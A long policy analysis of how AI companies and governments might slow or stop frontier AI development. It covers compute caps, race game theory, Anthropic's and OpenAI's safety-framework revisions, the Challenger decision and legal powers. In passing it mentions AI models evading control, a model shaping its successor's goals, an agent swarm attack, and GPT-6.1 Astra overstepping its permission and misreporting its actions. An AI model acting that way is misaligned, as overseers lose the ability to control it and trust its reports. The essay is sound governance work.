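These losses add up from one model to the next. Ten models that each bring a 10% improvement would set the company back about 13 days in total, while ten that each bring a 50% improvement would set it back about 47. The wait therefore has the largest effect when AI is improving itself quickly, which is when extra time is most valuable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* pointed out that people who doubt that AI will ever improve itself quickly have less reason to oppose the rule, since they would expect it to cause little delay.

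That proposal favoured a longer wait, perhaps nine months. Companies would then probably release their models to the public before using them for their own research, so outsiders could study each model before it helped to build the next one. This would avoid the problem that a release freeze creates by keeping models hidden from outsiders.

None of the waiting periods in the table comes close to the extra time Amodei had hoped for. Gould and Bostock noted that in his first essay on the subject he wrote of gaining "an extra year or two", and concluded that 60 to 90 days would not achieve this.

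### Limits on research computing

Researchers at the AI Futures Project think that a limit on computing power would gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed that AI companies should use no more than a fixed share of their computing power to make models more capable, and could use the rest for serving customers, safety research and filters against misuse. They roughly estimated that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly, by a year.

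This delay is much longer than the others because the limit continuously restricts training, experiments and the use of AI researchers at the same time. A company that postpones one run can use its computers for other work that advances its models, but a limit on research computing would prevent that. The limit would also disrupt users less than a deployment halt, since companies could use the freed computing power to serve them.

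Enforcement would be difficult. Much research improves both safety and capabilities, so a company could describe almost anything as safety work. *How to pace the US frontier* suggested requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, so that a company that used it to advance its own models would also help its competitors. A company might also pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and count this as serving a customer, so the rules would have to forbid the company from buying the data back.

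A waiting period would have many of the same problems. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that a company could break almost any such rule on unmonitored computers. He wanted companies to report how they use their computing power and outside auditors to check the reports.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rated limits on computing as about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. A limit slows research immediately, whereas a waiting period has more effect later on, so they considered a combination of the two best. They also thought the difference was small enough that people should support whichever was more feasible politically.

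### Limits compared with stops tied to safety cases

A limit on computing slows a company down whether or not it has found anything wrong with its models. The alternative is to let the company continue until it can no longer make a convincing safety case. Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, had two main objections to this alternative.

One concern was that the stop would come too late. He compared it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Even if every safety case were accurate, a company might already have developed methods that spies could steal and use elsewhere. A late stop would also leave governments little time to negotiate with other countries.

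Westover's other objection was that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve the next model. He expected companies to keep doing dangerous things, but with official approval. He also thought such a system could stop development for too long.

*How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published a few months earlier, was more favourable to safety cases. It argued that a fixed limit on computing gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak, although time is more valuable later, when the dangers are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. And if a company catches a model trying to make its successor share its goals, the company needs to stop using that model until it has fixed the problem, rather than just work more slowly.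 The proposal therefore considered a well-run system of risk assessments the best option in principle, but expected it to need more preparation and to be easier for companies or governments to abuse.

The two approaches are compatible because they serve different purposes. A limit on computing provides time without requiring anyone to prove that a model is dangerous, but only a halt can remove a dangerous model that is already running. Westover's objections are strong reasons not to rely on safety cases to decide how fast the whole field should move, but much weaker reasons to let a company ignore a specific fault it has found.

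Amodei disagrees with the AI Futures Project about how much delay is needed. He wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland replied that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. He wanted AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while the United States sought an agreement with China.

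This reflects a disagreement about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. If a year or two of careful work is enough, Amodei's waiting periods and tests could reasonably gain some of that time, though by the AI Futures Project's figures the waits would have to be much longer. If it will take decades, even the year that Larsen and Dean hope for is far too short, as they acknowledge.

The amount of safety research may matter as much as the delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduced the chance to 51%, without delaying any capability. The best rule Gan tested, which also cut capability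 research, reduced the chance by less than one further percentage point. In a milder scenario, the same transfer reduced the chance from 25% to 14%.

These results depend on Gan's assumption that more computing power reliably produces useful safety knowledge, and on how much service the model allows customers to lose. If safety research instead depends mainly on people having time to think, extra computing power will help less and a delay will help more. Even with the better policy, the first scenario ends in catastrophe about half the time.

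## Why companies avoid, weaken or shorten stops

A stop can benefit society overall and still lose money for the company that orders it, because most of the people it protects are outside the company. Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $200 million but has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, all of which a stop would prevent. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the company ought to stop. But if lawsuits and lost customers would make it pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $100 million, and it makes more money by releasing the model.

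Competition strengthens this incentive, because a company that stops alone gives its rivals time to overtake it.

### Two companies deciding whether to stop

Suppose two companies each have a model with the same dangerous capability. In each cell, the first number is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

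A does better by continuing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B stops, and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading US AI companies in July.

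A penalty for continuing changes the outcome if it is larger than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, A gets 2.5 from continuing if B stops and −0.5 if B continues, compared with 3 and 0 from stopping, so stopping is better in both cases. A penalty of 0.9 would not change A's choice, since A would still get slightly more from continuing in both cases. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of customers or staff.

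Verification alone doesn't help here, because proof that B has stopped just tells A that it can get 4 by continuing.

But continuing alone may be worth less than this, for instance because a company that races ahead may suffer the accident itself. Suppose it is worth only 2. A now prefers to stop if B stops (3 against 2) and to continue if B continues (1 against 0). If A thinks B will stop with probability q, stopping is worth 3q and continuing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so A should stop when q is above one half. An inspection that raises A's confidence that B will stop from 40% to 60% could be enough, without any fine.

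This works only if both companies see the payoffs this way. If B still expects to gain 4 by continuing alone, it will continue, and A will have to assume that it does.

Repetition can give companies a reason to stop even with the original payoffs. A company that continues while its rival stops gains 1 immediately, but it loses 2 in every later round if the rival then refuses to stop again. Stopping together is therefore worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. But a company that expects its next model to decide the race will not count on another round.

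### A race with one winner

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race of that kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, while a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others. Here e is the enmity between teams, and if e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

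Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap g. If the leader chooses a safety level s, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, the rival can win only by choosing a level below s − g, for a payoff just under s − g. If the rival lets the leader win, its payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The rival prefers to lose as long as s is no higher than g/e, so the leader sets s at g/e, or at full safety if g is larger than e. With a gap of 0.3 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity reduces it to 40%, but if the gap also shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%.

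Extra teams usually add to the danger because they narrow the gap between the best two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that gap averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

Information about capabilities can also add to the danger. With two teams and e = 1, teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. If they know both capabilities, the winner's safety level averages a third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. In a close race, a team that knows the gap can win for certain by being slightly less careful than its rival, so each keeps undercutting the other. If a team doesn't know the gap, being slightly less careful only slightly improves its chance of winning.

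In the model, the winner takes everything, safety always slows a team down, and teams choose once and can't make agreements. The AI industry differs on all these points, since several companies sell competing AI models and replace them every few months. The model still explains why a company with a lead of only a few months, which Amodei thinks the top US developers have over one another, has little time for caution. It also suggests being careful about what companies disclose, because proof that a rival has stopped can make stopping easier, while news of how capable the rival's AI model is may make it harder.

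### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), it was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies followed. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if its models reached a more dangerous level before the matching safeguards were ready.

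The commitment had an exception from the start. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. This exception was in a footnote, and many people believed that the pause was binding.

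On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped the commitment. The company promised to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its rivals did. More demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models, became recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more capable models were available by the time they ended.
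- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- Some of the later safeguards were probably impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described the highest of its five security levels as "currently not possible".

The argument behind all three was that a careful company that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research.

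Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, also objected that the old policy gave Anthropic's staff a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a high threshold. If the company declared that it had, it would have had to meet requirements it thought it couldn't meet. He also expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. In his view, the prisoner's dilemma was too optimistic a comparison, because some companies just behind the leaders would simply see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He thought pausing alone might still be right in some circumstances, but doubted that anyone could define them in advance.

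Critics replied that a policy isn't a promise if the company can revise it when it starts to restrict the company. Some said that Anthropic's own employees had told them to treat the policy as a firm commitment. Williams and Freund had first reacted negatively, but they thought the collective problem was real and that honesty was better than a commitment Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

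The critics are right that the old commitment was worth little to outsiders. A promise is useful mainly because it holds when the company would rather break it, and this one did not. Karnofsky is also right that if crossing a threshold has unbearable consequences, people have a reason not to notice when a model has crossed it. That is a good argument for milder consequences, such as a short pause with an outside review, but a weaker one for having no binding consequence at all.

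### What Anthropic's policy requires now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes an appendix on competitors, which was introduced in Version 3.0. In it, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
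| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Nothing in the table requires a delay when rivals are close behind and careless, which is when the industry as a whole is most dangerous. As Williams and Freund point out, before the policy change Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If every company adopted the new approach, each could wait for the others indefinitely.

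Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports. It revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May and its threshold for automated AI research in July. The July version was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, so the policy did not yet include the measures Amodei had announced two days earlier. The company plans to propose government policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

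### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its requirements in a field if another developer releases a system with a High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

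The clause apparently still stands, since OpenAI does not seem to have published its rewritten framework yet. On 28 September it was still working out how to codify its newer practices. There is no public sign that it has used the exception.

This exception is stricter than the one in Anthropic's second version, which applied when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. But it makes OpenAI's minimum depend on the least careful company. If OpenAI's filters blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 40%, OpenAI could drop to 41% and still be more protective.

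The condition about overall risk would limit this, but it becomes easier to meet as more companies lower their standards. Suppose an attacker has an independent 20% chance of getting past each company's weakened safeguards. With one company's model available, the attacker has a 20% chance of success, and with five, a 67% chance. The fifth company could truthfully say that it had added only eight percentage points to the attacker's chance.

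### The Challenger launch decision

A company can also fail to stop for reasons unrelated to competitors. A stop immediately reduces revenue and causes missed deadlines, while its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. If managers earn bonuses and promotions for launches, anyone who asks for a delay puts colleagues' rewards at risk on the basis of uncertain evidence.

The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger is an example. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, told NASA not to launch the next morning. They expected the rubber seals in the boosters to be at about 29°F (−2°C) and feared that they would be too stiff to hold back hot gas. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C).

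NASA's managers objected strongly, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves. Two engineers kept arguing against a launch, but a senior manager told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers then reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

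The presidential commission on the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. Roger Boisjoly, one of the company's engineers, testified that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. Nobody could have proved it unsafe that night, because there was so little experience of cold launches. OpenAI's half-hour rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

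The engineers also presented their evidence badly. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, some of which had launched in warm weather. NASA had data from 23 flights. Seals were damaged on all four flights below 65°F, but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 0.4% chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. A day's delay would have given the engineers time to make this comparison, and the weather might have been warmer by then.

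NASA had been lowering its standards for years. The design allowed no damage to the seals, but after several boosters had returned safely with damaged seals, managers began to treat some damage as acceptable. In 1985 NASA made the problem a formal reason not to launch, then waived that restriction for every flight that followed. Each waiver seemed reasonable because the previous flight had survived. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance".

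### Thresholds that move as they come near

AI companies also revise their thresholds as models approach them, usually with a plausible reason. Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | It splits this into a lower threshold (fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher) and a higher one (dramatically speeding up progress) |
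| February 2026 | It drops the lower threshold and defines the higher one as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| April 2026 | It specifies that AI capabilities must improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| July 2026 | It excludes cases in which AI speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows |

The timing of the February change looks bad. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed both the threshold and the requirement. In May 2025, the month it first activated a stricter set of safeguards, it had similarly narrowed the security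 standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, arguing that they added little to the risks in question.

The April and July changes are easier to defend. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't necessarily double progress, so doubling their productivity may not either. And if AI tools double the pace of research while other sources of progress run out, overall progress may not accelerate. Under the current definition, if a normal year brings the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold increase.

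Anthropic eventually declared the threshold met in November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, noted that a document dated the day before said the company's newest model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the threshold also counts expected progress. METR, an outside evaluator, had been less sure than Anthropic that the company was still below its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed that threshold.

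A company may change a threshold in good faith, since the early ones were guesses about models that nobody had built. A reasonable test is whether the company would have made the same change if its models had been far below the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have, so it matters who approves a revision and when it takes effect.

### Stops that investors and staff welcomed

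Companies can also benefit from stopping. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the pretraining delay, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra during its September pause, most outside experts who commented approved.

Amodei argues that such rewards can start a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he has an interest in defending the strategy, but the mechanism is plausible because a few researchers can be very valuable to an AI company. In the game above, losing recruits would work like a penalty for continuing.

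The rise in the share price is weak evidence. Anthropic's shares had only begun trading that month, and new shares often move sharply. If a typical daily move were 4%, a move of at least 7% up or down would happen by chance about one day in 12. Amodei's essay also contained several other announcements, and Nolan reported rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may have bought shares because they thought Anthropic's models were unusually powerful.

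Even if the delay caused the rise, it lasted six weeks, and customers kept every existing model. We can't tell from the rise how investors would react if a stop lasted a year or a competitor took Anthropic's customers. Jackson thought investors reacted less favorably to OpenAI in September, and the company has said its pause hurt it competitively.

Many people who work at AI companies want a way to slow down. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 of them published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz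 wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

The statement calls for the ability to slow down but doesn't commit any company to doing so. It also doesn't show which of the two games the companies are playing, because people would sign it in either one: both companies stopping is better than both continuing. Telling the games apart requires knowing whether a company would stop once it knew that its rival had.

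The little evidence on whether companies would join a shared stop is discouraging. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic said it saw no need to pause its own most capable models. But OpenAI was partly responding to faults in its own research environment, so this was not a fair test of whether Anthropic would join a shared stop. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, seemed open to one. In a September essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he doubted that any company could responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

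Employees can also punish a company that doesn't slow down. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, and that an employee who had resigned over safety spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. These departures may pressure the company, but they remove the people most likely to argue for the next stop.

### Promises that depend on rivals

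A company that won't promise to stop alone can promise to stop if its rivals do. This helps if each company really prefers a shared stop, but two companies with the same promise can both keep going while each waits for the other. They can avoid this by agreeing in advance which finding would trigger the stop, who would confirm it, and what day everyone would stop. They could also have the agreement take effect only once all the competitors it names have signed.

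According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of capability limits and to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet specified the limit or what would count as passing the check, so the proposal doesn't bind anyone.

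OpenAI also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. This would give companies a common measure of progress for setting the limits. But if they never agree on limits, *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that publishing this would have a drawback, because rivals would know more precisely how close the race was.

### Public triggers and slower revisions

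When a company has publicly said what would trigger a stop, continuing past that point is embarrassing. But embarrassment is sometimes not enough to hold a company to its commitment. Anthropic dropped its commitment even though it published the old policy, the new one and a detailed list of changes.

One reason it could disappear so easily is that Anthropic can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. A notice period would help. If Anthropic could strengthen its rules immediately but had to wait six months before weakening them, version 3.0 would have taken effect in late August 2026, and the old thresholds would still have applied to the July models that concerned METR. The company could also abolish the notice period, but if that change required six months' notice too, it couldn't escape a trigger that was only weeks away.

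Williams and Freund suggested other promises that Anthropic could make regardless of what its competitors do, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. These would cost much less than a pause, so a company would be less tempted to drop them.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can make it harder for a company to persuade itself that it is still below a threshold. METR, for example, had access to a private version of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could redact confidential information from METR's review, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

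Anthropic's policy requires a review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and omits important information from its public version. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. These rules are sensible, but reviewers can only criticise a decision to continue. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make that decision. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

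Evaluators could be even more useful between companies. An evaluator with access to two competitors could confirm to each that the other had stopped, without revealing how capable the other's models were. This would give the companies the assurance they need while avoiding much of the danger that *Racing to the Precipice* found in sharing information. Both companies would have to trust the evaluator to keep their secrets and to report a breach promptly.

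### Protection for staff who object

Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

These protections became less useful for stops when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Before then, an employee who thought the company was training a model without adequate safeguards could have reported that as a breach. Now the same decision may comply with the policy, so the employee may have no breach to report. In July, Anthropic also narrowed who must receive its full risk reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It had security reasons for this, but fewer employees can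 now check its reasoning against all the evidence.

Protecting staff who object is of limited use if their objections never reach the person who decides. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger, so a manager in Utah signed it. The NASA officials with the final say did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected. An AI company could require anyone approving a risky training run or release to read the strongest objection from its staff and answer it in writing. The people who objected should be able to send it themselves, because a manager who wants to go ahead may not pass it on.

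## What governments can order

A company can't rewrite a law the way it can rewrite its own promise to stop. Governments have four main powers over a dangerous AI model. They can require the developer to report what it knows, require tests before release, block the release, or order the developer to withdraw a model already in use.

| Measure | Report | Tests before release | Block a release | Withdrawal |
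|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, by the developer | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (mostly from December 2027) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only tests the company has promised | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Only tests the company has promised | No | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No | Voluntary | No | No |
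| White House accord | No | Voluntary | No | No |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | No | No | In effect | In effect |

### The European Union

The AI Act gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code allows between two and 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

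The Commission can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model. It can then tell the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk about which the evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Except in an emergency, the developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. It can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but a lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend the decision.

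These powers mostly begin when a model goes on the market, because the Act generally exempts earlier research. The Commission could have a chatbot recalled across the EU, but it probably couldn't stop a training run in California. It would also have had little power over the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack.

National authorities have similar powers over high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. Most breaches carry the same maximum fine. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main obligations from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

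The Commission does not appear to have ordered any withdrawal under the Act as of early December 2026. Italy used privacy law to block ChatGPT in 2023.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using over 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

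New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

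Neither law lets a state official stop a model. A report might still prompt the company to act, or give an attorney general evidence to seek a court order under more general laws.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It has the National Security Agency (NSA) run classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, and the agency's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A company that declines faces no penalty, and the order states that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing.

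The administration couldn't have created mandatory licensing this way in any case. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explained that licensing would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would have blocked it without that authority.

But a voluntary arrangement can still be hard to refuse. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Center for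 American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the framework was voluntary in name only. If so, a company that gives in to informal pressure has no written decision to appeal against, whereas formal licensing would give it one.

The White House accord of 29 September is weaker still. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI agreed that companies should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees all three. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

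### The order against Fable 5

The US government has already forced AI models off the market, using a law written for another purpose. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*), presumably because it couldn't check everyone's nationality.

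Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access*, 2026) and called the order disproportionate. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerabilities (quoted in Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

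The stop's main merit was its speed. But no published threshold had triggered it, and a company that doesn't know the details of a concern can't tell what to fix. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" and added that the government's bad relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether safety was the motive. Even if the safeguards were too weak, other developers couldn't learn from the order what standard they had to meet.

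### The bills in Congress and Anthropic's two proposals

Several proposals would give the federal government a proper legal power to stop a model, or create a process that could lead to such a power. Congress does not appear to have passed any of them by early December 2026. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would ban the release of an advanced system whose developer had not taken part in a federal testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk and set licensing requirements for those evaluators.

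Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. By the end of November Amodei was asking for much stronger legislation.

| | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could block | Release or use | Release and internal training |
| Trigger | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | A model reaches a capability threshold without matching safety and security |
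| Who decides | A federal court, on a petition from the Commerce Department | The government, through a defined process |
| Outside evaluators | Periodic assessments | Staff embedded in the company |

The October draft covers only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, and the court would decide "without deference" to either the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). The court would also have to consider how a stop would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.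 A judge could hardly ignore that harm, since it is at least part of what Commerce would have to prove, but the wording does favour the developer.

The burden of proof matters more. In the earlier example, a model that failed the test had a 30% chance of being dangerous, and stopping was worthwhile if that chance was above 10%. If a judge read "imminent risk" to mean that disaster was more likely than not, the government would lose the case even though the stop was justified.

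The word "imminent" also limits the draft's power to block a model. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the attack on Hugging Face as a main reason to slow down. He acknowledged that it had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet in six to 12 months. A danger that far off is hardly imminent, so the power to block a model would be of little use against it. The draft does have separate provisions on containment failures and automated AI research, which Hashim considered better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

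The November principles would allow an earlier stop, because the government would only have to show that a model had crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready. OpenAI's August finding about Astra would meet that standard. The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra might not fit either proposal, because the problem was that it overstepped its permission and misreported what it had done.

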